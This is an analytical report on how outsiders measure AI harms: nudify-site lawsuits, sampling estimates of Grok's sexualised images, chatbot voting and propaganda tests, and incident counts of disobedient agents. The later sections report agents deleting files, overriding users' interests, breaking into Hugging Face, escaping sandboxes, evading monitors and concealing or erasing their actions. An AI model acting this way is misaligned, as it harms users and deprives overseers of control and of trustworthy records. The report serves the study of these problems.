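In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of sixteen nudify sites. The sites had drawn more than 200 million visits in six months, according to the Los Angeles Times article *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit* (2024). The city didn't yet know who some of the owners were. It found out partly by contacting companies that provided search or payment services to the sites, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites using AI*.

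The city named them in an amended complaint in March 2025. Public records had led Bellingcat to two of the defendants, Itai Tech and the Florida company Sol Ecom, in an investigation a year earlier. There is no public sign that the city relied on Bellingcat's work. The city attorney, David Chiu, said the case began when two of his lawyers read an article about teenage victims.

One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and accept a permanent ban on running sites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography. By June 2025, ten sites were offline or blocked in California, some with help from the companies that manage domain names, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025). By February 2026, the total had reached eleven and a second defendant had settled. The city expected to win by default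 against at least three other defendants, including Itai Tech, according to Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026).

In the UK, Ofcom (2025) fined Itai Tech £50,000 because Undress lacked proper age checks, and another £5,000 for failing to answer a request for information. The regulator thus confirmed that the company named on the Undress site ran it. But the fines may be hard to collect. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* reported that the company had recently applied to strike itself off the British register. An owner can abandon a front company and set up another for much less than the fines.

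The closures don't seem to have reduced demand. Ten leading nudify sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, up 4% in six months, according to *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* from Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Indicator also found more than 25,000 advertisements for such services on Meta's platforms that year.

### Following the apps and the advertisers

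Investigators have since turned to the larger companies that these services depend on. For *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (July 2025), Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed 85 sites by hand. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users sign in with a Google account. Google can withdraw its sign-in service without knowing who owns a site, so this mapping can be useful even when investigators can't identify the owner.

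App stores offer another way to trace operators, because each app has a developer account. In November 2026, a network of more than 400 apps and websites came to light. Many posed as harmless tools and revealed their real function only after installation. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that investigators traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network hiding sexually abusive* (2026).

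In July, San Francisco demanded that Apple remove eight nudify apps and Google remove five, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). In October, Apple changed its rules to explicitly ban disguised nudify apps. In *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, the campaigner Sherman (2026) calls this change close to empty talk because Apple's earlier rules already prohibited such apps.

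The largest figures in this debate come from Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), which counted 135 apps that test accounts for a 13-year-old could reach, with 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue. These totals cover everything people did with the apps. Sherman counts the chatbot Grok as a nudify app, and most people who download a general chatbot don't do so to make fake nudes. Sherman also describes the $3.9 billion as Apple's and Google's revenue, but the Tech Transparency Project attributes it to the apps.

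An analyst has to establish that a service exists before counting it. 404 Media's *A Network of AI ‘Nudify’ Sites Are a Front for Notorious Russian* describes several sites that promised to undress people in photographs but were built to infect visitors with password-stealing software. Testing a site by uploading a photograph of a real person would be wrong and may be a crime. ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) notes that recent UK legislation covers creating nudified images as well as sharing them. Victims' complaints and payment records are safer evidence.

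### Where the trail breaks

Shared hosting is the easiest trap to fall into. Among the 85 sites that Lakatos and Mantzarlis reviewed, the chance that two picked at random would both use Amazon or Cloudflare is:

(62 ÷ 85) × (61 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.53

More than half of all possible pairs of sites would therefore share a server, even if every site had a different owner. Analysts should check how many other sites use a server before they treat it as a link, and they should compare dates, because two services may have rented the same address a year apart.

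Resellers cause a similar problem. The Tech Transparency Project found that many advertisements for nudify apps on Facebook and Instagram named an advertising agency, GatherOne, as both advertiser and payer. The agency's name identifies who placed the advertisement but not who owns the app. According to The Next Web (2026), some advertisers had registered as "ddd" or "111", leaving investigators no company to look up.

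Some businesses resell access to AI models, and a small firm may buy that access through a marketplace that offers models from many developers. The firm's customers see its brand, the developer may see only the marketplace's account, and an outside analyst can't observe the requests passing between them. If the firm switches to a cheaper model, its website and company records stay the same. Tracing a product's owner therefore doesn't show which model the product uses, and investigators may need the firm's invoices or logs to find out.

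Open-weight models are even harder to trace, because anyone can copy one without creating a sales record, and a model running on a private machine is much less visible. SentinelLABS found the same few model families on servers across thousands of networks, so learning that a service uses Llama, the most common family, barely narrows down who operates it. An operator can also modify a model and rename it, in which case a team may be able to show who collected the money for a service but have to record the model as unknown.

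## Sampling what a system puts out in public

Investigators can measure what an AI service publishes without knowing who owns it or which model it uses. They can use the same method that disinformation researchers use to estimate, for example, how many posts about an election contain a false claim. They define the full set of outputs they want to describe and draw a sample in which every output has the same chance of selection. They then label each sampled output by a written rule and scale the result up to the full set.

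Analysts can use a random sample of a system's public outputs to estimate what share is harmful, because the sample includes ordinary outputs too. Complaints, like the posts the Observatory collects, can't provide that estimate, because hardly anyone posts a screenshot of a chatbot behaving normally. A random sample also includes outputs that harmed people who never found out or were too embarrassed to complain.

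### How outsiders counted Grok's images

Most image generators, including the "nudify" services, deliver images privately, but xAI's chatbot Grok also has a public account on X. A user can mention the account in a reply and ask it to alter somebody's photograph, and it posts the result in the same thread. On 31 December 2025 Elon Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and users flooded the account with requests to undress women and children. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to the *New York Times* article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

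AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, published an early sample on 5 January in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). Bouchaud collected 20,000 of Grok's images without filtering for content and used a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to label whether each showed a person, the person's apparent age and gender, and whether the person wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. Bouchaud also collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok. Over 95% were replies, and almost all of those came from someone other than the original poster, which fits the many accounts of strangers altering women's photographs.

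Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed one day of images in early January and found about 6,700 an hour that were sexually suggestive or "nudifying", according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). Two larger estimates appeared on 22 January. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women in 525,000 images and another to judge whether the images were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the non-profit that X had earlier sued over its data collection, used an AI tool to help label a random sample of 20,000 images.

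| Source of the count | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | Images from 1 to 7 January, scaled to 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
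| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Photorealistic people in sexual positions or revealing clothing, or images showing sexual fluids | 65%, or 3 million |

The percentages differ partly because they describe different things. In Bouchaud's sample, women made up 81% of the people in minimal attire. Counting only women gives:

0.53 × 0.81 ≈ 0.43

That is close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found, although the two samples overlap by only a day. CCDH reached a higher figure using a definition that included men and children, as well as clothed people in sexual positions. None of these definitions is wrong, but an official who quoted 41% one week and 65% the next could give the impression that the problem was quickly getting worse.

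### Recomputing the estimate of three million

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's results. CCDH found that 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images were sexualised, and from this estimated that there were 3,002,712 sexualised images overall. That implies about 4.62 million images in total, so each sampled image represents about 231.

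With a random sample, the 95% margin of error depends on the share found and the number of images sampled:

Share = 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 0.64975

Margin = 1.96 × √(0.64975 × 0.35025 ÷ 20,000) ≈ 0.00661

0.00661 × 4.62 million ≈ 31,000

The estimate therefore runs from about 2.97 million to 3.03 million. This range accounts only for random sampling error and assumes that the total was right and that the AI tool labelled every image correctly.

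CCDH reported its tool's accuracy as an F1 score of 95%, which combines precision (the share of flagged images that belong in the category) with recall (the share of images in the category that the tool flags). If both were 95%, the wrongly flagged images would balance the missed ones and the estimate would need no correction. But a tool with 91% precision and 99.4% recall has the same F1 score, and the true total would then be about 2.75 million. If those two figures were reversed, it would be about 3.28 million. Labelling errors could therefore affect the estimate several times more than sampling error, and a larger sample wouldn't reduce them. CCDH could have narrowed this range by publishing precision and recall separately.

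The estimate for children is less certain. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of likely children, which it scaled up to 23,338. The same calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, again without allowing for labelling errors. Among 20,000 images, Bouchaud checked by hand those that Gemini had labelled as showing someone aged 18 or younger, and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire. The gap between 30 and 101 is too large to be chance. The surge in early January, the different rules and the difficulty of judging age from a picture may each explain part of it.

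Later accounts dropped some of this uncertainty. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. But 23,000 is the middle of the range, and CCDH's rule included swimwear, which may not meet the legal definition. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all three million images as non-consensual. But CCDH didn't examine the prompts, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* points out, so it couldn't separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented ones.

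### What changed after X restricted Grok

On 8 January X limited image creation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that the account would no longer edit images of real people into revealing clothing. AI Forensics took a second sample on 13 and 14 January and found that the share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% (*AI-Generated Image Abuse*, 2026).

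This is strong evidence that the problem on X had shrunk, but weaker evidence that the second restriction worked, since at least some of the sample probably came before it. Restricting the feature to subscribers may have driven away most of the people using it for abuse, or they may have lost interest. The number of harmful images must also have fallen faster than their share, because Grok was posting far fewer images overall.

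After the second restriction, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Under a labelling rule that counted only bikinis and underwear, this substitution would have looked like an improvement. Analysts should therefore keep the original rule for comparison and add a second rule for whatever users ask for next.

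CCDH also used its sample to check how well X removed images. On 15 January, 29% of the sampled images of children were still accessible, according to Engadget. Some images remained available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts. A regulator can learn from complaints that X failed to remove a particular image, but CCDH could use its sample to estimate how often that happened.

Neither restriction covered Grok's own app and website, where AI Forensics found that Grok would make far more explicit images. Those images are private unless users share them, so nobody outside the company could take a comparable sample. According to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, researchers told *WIRED* months later that the new filters seemed to have reduced the undressing of real people, but the magazine still found explicit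 videos of apparently synthetic women.

### The official cases and their use of the counts

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January and opened an investigation on 12 January, ten days before the two largest estimates appeared. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) refers to "widespread reports" about Grok but cites no outside count. Digital Policy Alert records that on 3 February Ofcom concluded that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case. The investigation therefore concerns X, the platform where the images appeared.

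Ofcom then ran its own tests of X and Grok on X in February and March, using accounts it managed, according to its *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated). It also used its legal powers to gather evidence from the company. It found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography behind X's age checks, and X fixed this.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including how it handles reports and complaints. Ofcom has made no finding yet and expects to publish another update before the end of 2026. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

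The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, four days after the large estimates came out. It is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's functions to the platform. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the risks "seem to have materialised" but gives no figure. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. That omission may matter more to the case than the exact number of images. The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December, the week a separate EU ban on AI nudification tools took effect.

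American officials made more use of the counts. On 16 January, California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026) mentioned "one analysis" in which more than half of 20,000 images showed people in minimal clothing. It doesn't name the analysts, but the sample matches Bouchaud's. A week later, 35 attorneys general demanded further action, and the Illinois Attorney General's *ATTORNEY GENERAL RAOUL DEMANDS ACTION FROM XAI* (2026) cited 6,700 images an hour without naming Oh. The article by Conger and colleagues is among the documents for a House Judiciary Committee meeting in February.

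These officials used the figures to show that the problem was large enough to demand a response, and they didn't have to prove the figures to do that. They didn't name the researchers, which made it harder for readers to check the definitions. A regulator that wanted to base a fine on the number of illegal images would need X's own records and a labelling rule that followed the law.

Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that helps victims of online abuse, asked the Amsterdam District Court to ban Grok's undressing functions. xAI argued that it had taken measures against misuse. The court rejected this argument and banned Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images after Offlimits showed that it had used Grok to make a video of a nude person shortly before the hearing, according to Al Jazeera's *Dutch court bans xAI’s Grok from generating nonconsensual nude images*.

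On 26 March the court banned the companies from generating images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. It also barred X from offering Grok on its platform while people could misuse it this way, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. The penalty is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. One successful test was useful because the dispute was about whether Grok could still produce such images, which an estimate of three million images from January could not show.

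### When analysts have to ask the questions themselves

Offlimits obtained its video by prompting Grok. Anyone studying chatbots systematically usually has to do the same, because most conversations are private. This is testing rather than passive observation, since the output wouldn't exist without the tester's prompt.

In October 2025, shortly before a parliamentary election, the Dutch data-protection authority (the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, or AP) tested the chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat as voting advisers. It gave them the views of made-up voters and compared their advice with that of two established Dutch voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas. In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots put either the far-right PVV or the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA first. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats, almost never came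 first, even when the voter's views matched their positions exactly.

That last result is the most persuasive, because the AP knew which party each of those voters should have been matched with. The 56% alone would be hard to interpret, since two parties might be the correct first match that often in some groups of voters. The AP warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice and called on the companies to prevent it. Its test couldn't show how many people had asked for such advice or changed their vote because of it.

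In July 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for Russian state influence. It used 300 queries about the war in Ukraine, in five languages, and deliberately varied their wording. About 18% of the responses cited sources linked to the Russian state, including outlets under EU sanctions. Such sources appeared in just over 10% of responses to neutral questions, 18% of responses to biased ones, and about a quarter of responses to requests for help with a pro-Russian argument.

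OpenAI told *WIRED* that it takes steps to stop people using ChatGPT to spread false information, including material from state-backed actors. It also said the findings seemed to concern web search results, which ChatGPT labels as such, rather than answers from the model alone. The distinction affects the remedy, because OpenAI could exclude a source from search without retraining the model, but it matters much less to a user who reads the answer. xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

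A chatbot may cite a state outlet to describe Russia's position without repeating a falsehood. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested for falsehoods more directly in March 2025. It chose 15 false claims from the pro-Russian network that VIGINUM had called Portal Kombat and put each to ten chatbots in three ways. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of the 450 responses. Later that year, researchers in Manchester and Bern found a much lower rate, 5% of 416 responses from four chatbots. They argued that the chatbots cited the network mainly when better sources were scarce.

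The two teams used different chatbots, claims and wordings, so both figures could be right. Neither measures how often ordinary users receive propaganda. For that, an analyst would have to weight the results by how often people ask each kind of question. Suppose that 90% of real questions about Ukraine were neutral, 8% biased and 2% hostile. Using ISD's rates, rounded to 10%, 18% and 25%, the overall share would be:

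(0.90 × 10%) + (0.08 × 18%) + (0.02 × 25%) ≈ 11%

The real proportions are unknown outside the companies, though donated conversations could give a rough idea.

### The legal difference between watching and testing

An analyst who samples public posts mainly has to deal with data protection and access. An analyst who tests the system by querying it also has to consider the service's terms, which may ban automated queries or false account details. A regulator may have powers that help with these restrictions, but a think tank working under a government grant usually doesn't.

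A tester who checks whether a model will make sexual images of children could commit an offence if the model produces them, even if the purpose is to protect children. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised testers do this work legally, and other teams should leave it to them. To test for sexual images of adults, a team can use a photograph of a consenting colleague but should avoid Grok's public account, which would post the result for everyone to see.

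Ofcom is expanding its own testing. It planned research for summer 2026 on how paid search and generative AI interfaces respond to queries that could produce content harmful to children. In its *Transparency notice* (2026), it also announced research on AI chatbot services. A regulator can easily send thousands of identical requests through an API. But the consumer app may add hidden instructions, filters or web search, so the regulator should repeat a smaller set of tests in the app before drawing conclusions about what children see.

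### Common errors and their remedies

| Error | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Leading prompts | Write neutral, biased and hostile versions, and report each separately |
| Unstable outputs | Repeat every prompt in new sessions, and publish the spread of results as well as the average |
| Personalisation | Start with new accounts that have no stored memories, then change one feature at a time, such as age or location |
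| Changing versions | Finish each round within a few days, record the version, and rerun a fixed set of prompts every month |
| Disputed labels | Publish the rule with borderline examples, have two people label a random subset separately, and give totals under a narrow and a broad rule |
| Samples skewed by platform search | Collect from randomly chosen minutes instead of ranked results, and compare the number found with an independent total |

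Repeating prompts can make a result look more precise than it is. Suppose a team asks 20 questions 50 times each and gets 1,000 answers. If one question always produces a falsehood and the others never do, the measured rate of falsehoods is 5%. Another set of 20 questions might contain no such question, or three of them, so the true margin of error is much wider than it would be with 1,000 different questions. The team would learn more by asking 200 questions five times each.

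Manual checks also need to be large enough to detect small errors. Bouchaud confirmed Gemini's labels by examining 100 images, but a sample of that size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Such a check could show that a figure of 53% was badly wrong, but not distinguish 53% from 48%. Checking 1,000 images would reduce the margin to about three points.

Platform search can distort a sample. Results may contain a larger share of shocking images than Grok's output as a whole if they favour popular posts, and will contain a smaller share if the platform has already deleted the worst images. Bouchaud collected posts on 2 January that dated back to Christmas Day, so the sample lacked any image that X or a user had already removed. A team can measure this loss by saving a small sample as posts appear, searching for the same posts a week later and counting how many are missing.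 This requires the platform's cooperation or a reliable supplier of data, and neither is guaranteed. Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into such images.

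## What public counts can and cannot show

Outsiders could sample Grok's images because its account posted them publicly. Coding agents do most of their work on private computers, so the Loss of Control Observatory has to count what users report. Its best-known finding is a 4.9-fold rise in incidents. Shaffer Shane and colleagues identified 65 between 12 October and 12 November 2025, and 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026.

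### What the comparison rules out

Both periods lasted 32 days, so the average rose from 2.0 incidents a day to 10.0. This increase is very unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers used a Mann-Whitney test, which compares every day in one period with every day in the other, and the later day had more incidents in about 99% of pairs, counting ties as half.

A general increase in complaints about AI can't explain most of the rise in incidents. Posts that passed the first screen rose 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI along with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, from 151,683 to 192,479. If incidents had only kept pace with the posts that passed the screen, the last period would have had about 111 incidents instead of 319.

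Several other explanations remain. More people may have been using agents, since OpenClaw and new versions of Claude, Codex and Gemini came out during the study. Users may have paid more attention to disobedient agents, especially after Summer Yue's post in February. They may also have attached better screenshots, so more posts met the threshold. Or the agents may have behaved worse. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge all these possibilities and say finding the main causes will take further work.

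The count depends on three quantities multiplied together:

posted incidents = uses × share of uses that go wrong × share of those that users notice and post with evidence

The published figures fit two different explanations, even if posting habits stayed the same. If use of agents grew sevenfold over the period and the share of uses that went wrong fell by 30%, the count would rise to 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 times its starting level, although agents had become safer to use. If use only doubled, agents would have to misbehave about two and a half times as often per use to produce the same rise.

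The share of screened posts that became incidents also rose, from about 0.2% to 0.6%. This looks like better evidence of a change in behaviour, but a shift from posts about chatbots to posts about agents could produce it too. Suppose 0.1% of posts about chatbots count as incidents, compared with 2% of those about agents, which can delete things. If posts about agents went from 5% of screened posts to 27%, the overall share would rise from about 0.2% to 0.6% with no change in how either kind of product behaved. The Observatory could test this by calculating the trend separately for chatbots and agents, and then for individual products.

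### Whether July 2026 was a record

The Observatory announced new figures in late August, and the July count was nearly double June's. *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (The News International, 2026) was typical of the coverage. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, gives enough detail to compare the July count with the original study.

| Period | Incidents | Incidents a day |
|---|---|---|
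| 12 October to 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February to 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | 338 | 11.3 |

Incidents in July were almost level with February and March. The record comes from the 30 days to 7 August, which averaged 11.3 incidents a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. If the March peak also covered 30 days, the difference is about 23 incidents. Two such periods would typically differ by about 26 through random variation alone, so the new record could easily be due to chance. The rise from June to July is far too large to be explained by chance.

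An official could therefore truthfully say that incidents had risen fivefold since October, doubled since June or barely changed since March. The fall between March and June, when the count roughly halved, is the hardest change to interpret. Anyone who takes the earlier rise as evidence that agents were behaving worse also has to explain the fall. Developers may have fixed some faults, or users may have stopped posting about deleted files once these were no longer new to them. News coverage could also have raised the count again in late July, when OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

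A change of method could explain part of either movement. It is unclear from the press coverage whether the Observatory used the same keyword list, scoring model and prompt throughout, or whether its access to X changed. The starting date of the larger total is also unclear. IT之家's headline gives 1,664 incidents for 2026, but its article describes that number only as the total identified by 9 August, which might include the previous autumn. The Observatory could settle these questions by publishing daily counts and the version of the method used for each. Until then, the figures support a rise in incidents since June, but not the conclusion that agents are behaving worse than they did in March.

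Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports the Observatory's finding that a growing proportion of incidents are more severe, because they involve more deception or a larger departure from what the user wanted. Wider use alone wouldn't obviously explain this, since mild and severe incidents should grow at the same rate if more people were using the same agents in the same way. But people may also have begun giving agents harder tasks and wider permissions, which would create more opportunities for serious misconduct.

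### How conflict monitors turn reports into events

Researchers who study wars have spent decades counting events that they didn't witness. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED), a non-profit, records political violence and protests around the world. Its researchers compile a list of events from news stories, reports by local organisations and selected social media accounts. Each entry gives the event's date, place, type (such as a battle or an attack on civilians) and the groups involved. Separate codes show how precisely the sources establish the date and place.

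ACLED defines each event by its type, the groups involved, the place and the day, so a battle that lasts three days counts as three events. When reports disagree about the number of deaths, researchers generally use the more conservative figure, and they revise old entries as better information arrives. When ACLED adds a source, it tries to apply that source to earlier periods too, so that better coverage doesn't look like a rise in violence.

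An AI monitoring team could adopt most of this. It might define an event as one type of action by one operator's agent on one day. If an agent deleted files on Monday and again on Tuesday, that would count as two events. The Observatory merges similar reports up to 60 days apart, so it would probably count them as one. Either rule works, but the team has to apply the same one every month. It should also have a code for an unknown model, so that analysts don't guess.

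Careful coding doesn't remove reporting bias, the difference between what happens and what people report. The political scientist Nils Weidmann compared news-based records of violence in Afghanistan with the US military's own records. He found that attacks in areas with mobile phone coverage were more likely to reach the news. A researcher who had only the news reports might have concluded that mobile phones caused violence.

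The Observatory has a similar problem, because software developers posted most of this year's cases. Developers know what a log should look like, and many already discuss their tools on X. A hospital administrator whose agent quietly changes a rota may not recognise the fault, and may not be allowed to post a screenshot. A new agent that developers adopt faster than hospitals do may therefore look unusually dangerous. Weidmann could measure the bias in news coverage because the military kept separate records. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is usually the company's logs.

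### Estimating what nobody reported

Casualty researchers sometimes estimate the number of unreported deaths by comparing lists. Witnesses told Peru's Truth and Reconciliation Commission about roughly 24,000 people who had been killed or disappeared in the country's internal conflict. The commission compared names across several organisations' records and estimated in 2003 that the true total was about 69,000.

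The simplest version needs two lists. Suppose an observatory finds 300 incidents on X in which coding agents deleted files without permission, and a separate team finds 60 in public bug reports from the same period. When they compare details, they find 12 incidents on both lists, so the observatory found 12 of the other team's 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all incidents, there were about 300 ÷ 0.2 = 1,500.

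Chapman's formula adjusts this calculation because it tends to give too high an answer when the overlap is small:

estimate = (300 + 1) × (60 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 1,411

The two lists contain 348 different incidents, so the estimate implies that about 1,060 others appear in neither. The estimate is very imprecise, with a usual 95% range of about 770 to 2,050 total incidents, because it depends heavily on the 12 matches between the lists.

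Matching errors matter for the same reason. If analysts fail to recognise four of the 12 shared incidents, the estimate rises to 2,039. Removing usernames, as the Observatory does, makes this mistake more likely.

The method also assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. Suppose the second team reads the observatory's list and copies 20 incidents from it. Its list grows to 80 and the overlap to 32:

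(301 × 81) ÷ 33 − 1 ≈ 738

The copied cases almost halve the estimate, although no incident has been prevented, because they make it look as if the observatory had found 40% of all incidents. Dramatic cases also make the estimate too low, even without copying, because both lists are likely to include a deleted company database and miss a deleted holiday photo.

With three or more lists, statisticians can model some of these connections, but they still have to choose a model. In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon reanalysed the Peruvian data and estimated about 48,000 deaths. Researchers who had worked on the original estimate rejected his analysis. An AI monitoring team would have less reliable data than they did, because the only record of a deleted folder may be an anonymous post, while a killing has a named victim. The team should therefore publish any estimate as a wide range and show how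 the range changes under different assumptions.

### Why the incident databases disagree

Many public AI incident databases share sources, so they can't simply be used as separate lists in Chapman's formula. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that its tracker classifies incidents taken from the AI Incident Database. Every incident in the tracker is therefore also in the database, and applying the formula to the two would suggest that the database had missed nothing.

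The OECD's monitor takes its data from Event Registry, a service that collects news articles. The OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) is a single entry about the Observatory's July figures. The Observatory collected more than 300 reported incidents from X, the press covered its figures, and the OECD's monitor recorded that coverage as one incident. Someone who compared the two lists would find almost no matching cases, even though one was a source for the other.

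The databases also count different things. The AI Incident Database has reached incident number 1,697, close to the Observatory's 1,664, but it includes human misuse of surveillance systems, which the Observatory deliberately leaves out. Incident 1,697, for example, is about a Californian police officer who reportedly used a licence-plate reader system to track a woman he was seeing. The OECD monitor lists about 18,700 entries, including "hazards", which are events that could lead to harm. One recent entry is about students using AI-enabled smart glasses to cheat in exams.

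| Count | What it includes | Main source | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observatory | Signs of disobedience or concealment in deployed AI | Users' posts on X | 306 in July 2026 |
| AI Incident Database | Many kinds of AI-related harm, including human misuse | Mostly news reports | Entries numbered up to at least 1,697 |
| OECD monitor | AI incidents and hazards of all kinds | News articles | About 18,700 |
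| METR | Agents' actions clearly against a user's intention | Its own tests and company documents | 44 |

News-based databases work well for harms that journalists cover, such as deaths, lawsuits and scandals involving public bodies. They are much less useful for incidents such as an agent changing its own permissions without causing lasting damage. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database contained only a small fraction of the incidents they had identified on X.

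METR's list has a different bias, toward companies that publish more. Of its 44 incidents, 24 came from public documents, with 21 from recent Anthropic system cards, the reports that the company publishes with new models, and three from an OpenAI blog post. This doesn't show that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, because a company that published nothing would have added no incidents to this count. If a regulator ranked companies by such counts, it would give them a reason to disclose less.

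### What users' posts missed in the summer of 2026

In the most serious known AI incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Because the test was internal, no user saw the break-in or complained about it. The Institute for Security and Technology relied on the companies' own reports to analyse the case. The Observatory excludes experiments, so it would have been right to leave the break-in out of its July count.

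Even if the Observatory had included the attack, the total would have risen by only one incident. The Observatory's other cases include an OpenClaw agent in Australia that removed a stranger from the waiting list for a popular gym class to get its user a place, apparently without the user's knowledge. Both cases are worth recording, but a minister who looked only at the monthly total could not tell them apart.

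OpenAI could have learned of the attack much sooner than the public did. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) describes OpenAI's finding that monitors reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. Those monitors weren't running during the test. Outside investigators later spent six days at OpenAI's premises studying about 1,300 transcripts before they concluded what the agents had been looking for, and searching X could not have replaced that access.

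Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as trying to bypass safeguards, escape test environments or avoid monitors. Many of the episodes weren't yet public.

The ratio of the Observatory's 306 to these tens of thousands, about 1%, does not measure the share of misconduct that users post about. The companies' figure covers internal tests as well as real use, and failed attempts as well as successful ones. Some of the tests were designed to provoke misbehaviour. Most of the episodes aren't known to have caused any harm outside the companies.

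The companies' figure also depends on how much testing they do. In its report on Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic disclosed that the model had tried to escape a sandbox, a closed test environment, in 1.5% of runs of one test, and emphasised that the task was impossible to complete without escaping. At that rate, the same model would make 300 attempts in 20,000 runs and 3,000 in 200,000. Companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, according to Mills, so a careful company could easily report more episodes than a careless one.

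Companies also find more incidents when they search harder. Matias and Zhang point out that after the Hugging Face break-in, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The number of known incidents rose because staff went back through their records. Reporting bias therefore affects counts that depend on engineers' searches as well as those that depend on users' reports.

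Investigators outside the companies have found other cases in technical records. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) uses public website scans to trace agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the previously reported incidents. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* includes cases whose model and operator are still unknown. These records can be incomplete too. *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026) reports that investigators found evidence of agents using unusual tactics to erase records.

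### When agents hide what they did

The Observatory set out to find scheming, which is covert by definition, but its method works best when an agent fails to hide what it did. If an agent deletes a file and replaces it with a convincing copy, the user will not notice and so will not post about it.

The number of public posts about a problem can fall while the problem gets worse. Suppose a coding agent misbehaves in 1,000 sessions a month. Users notice 30% of these cases and post about one in ten of those, which gives 30 posts. An update then doubles the misbehaviour to 2,000 sessions but makes it harder to see, so users notice only 10%. If they still post about one in ten of the cases they notice, the number of posts drops to 20. A minister who saw only this one-third fall might credit the developer with an improvement when misbehaviour had doubled.

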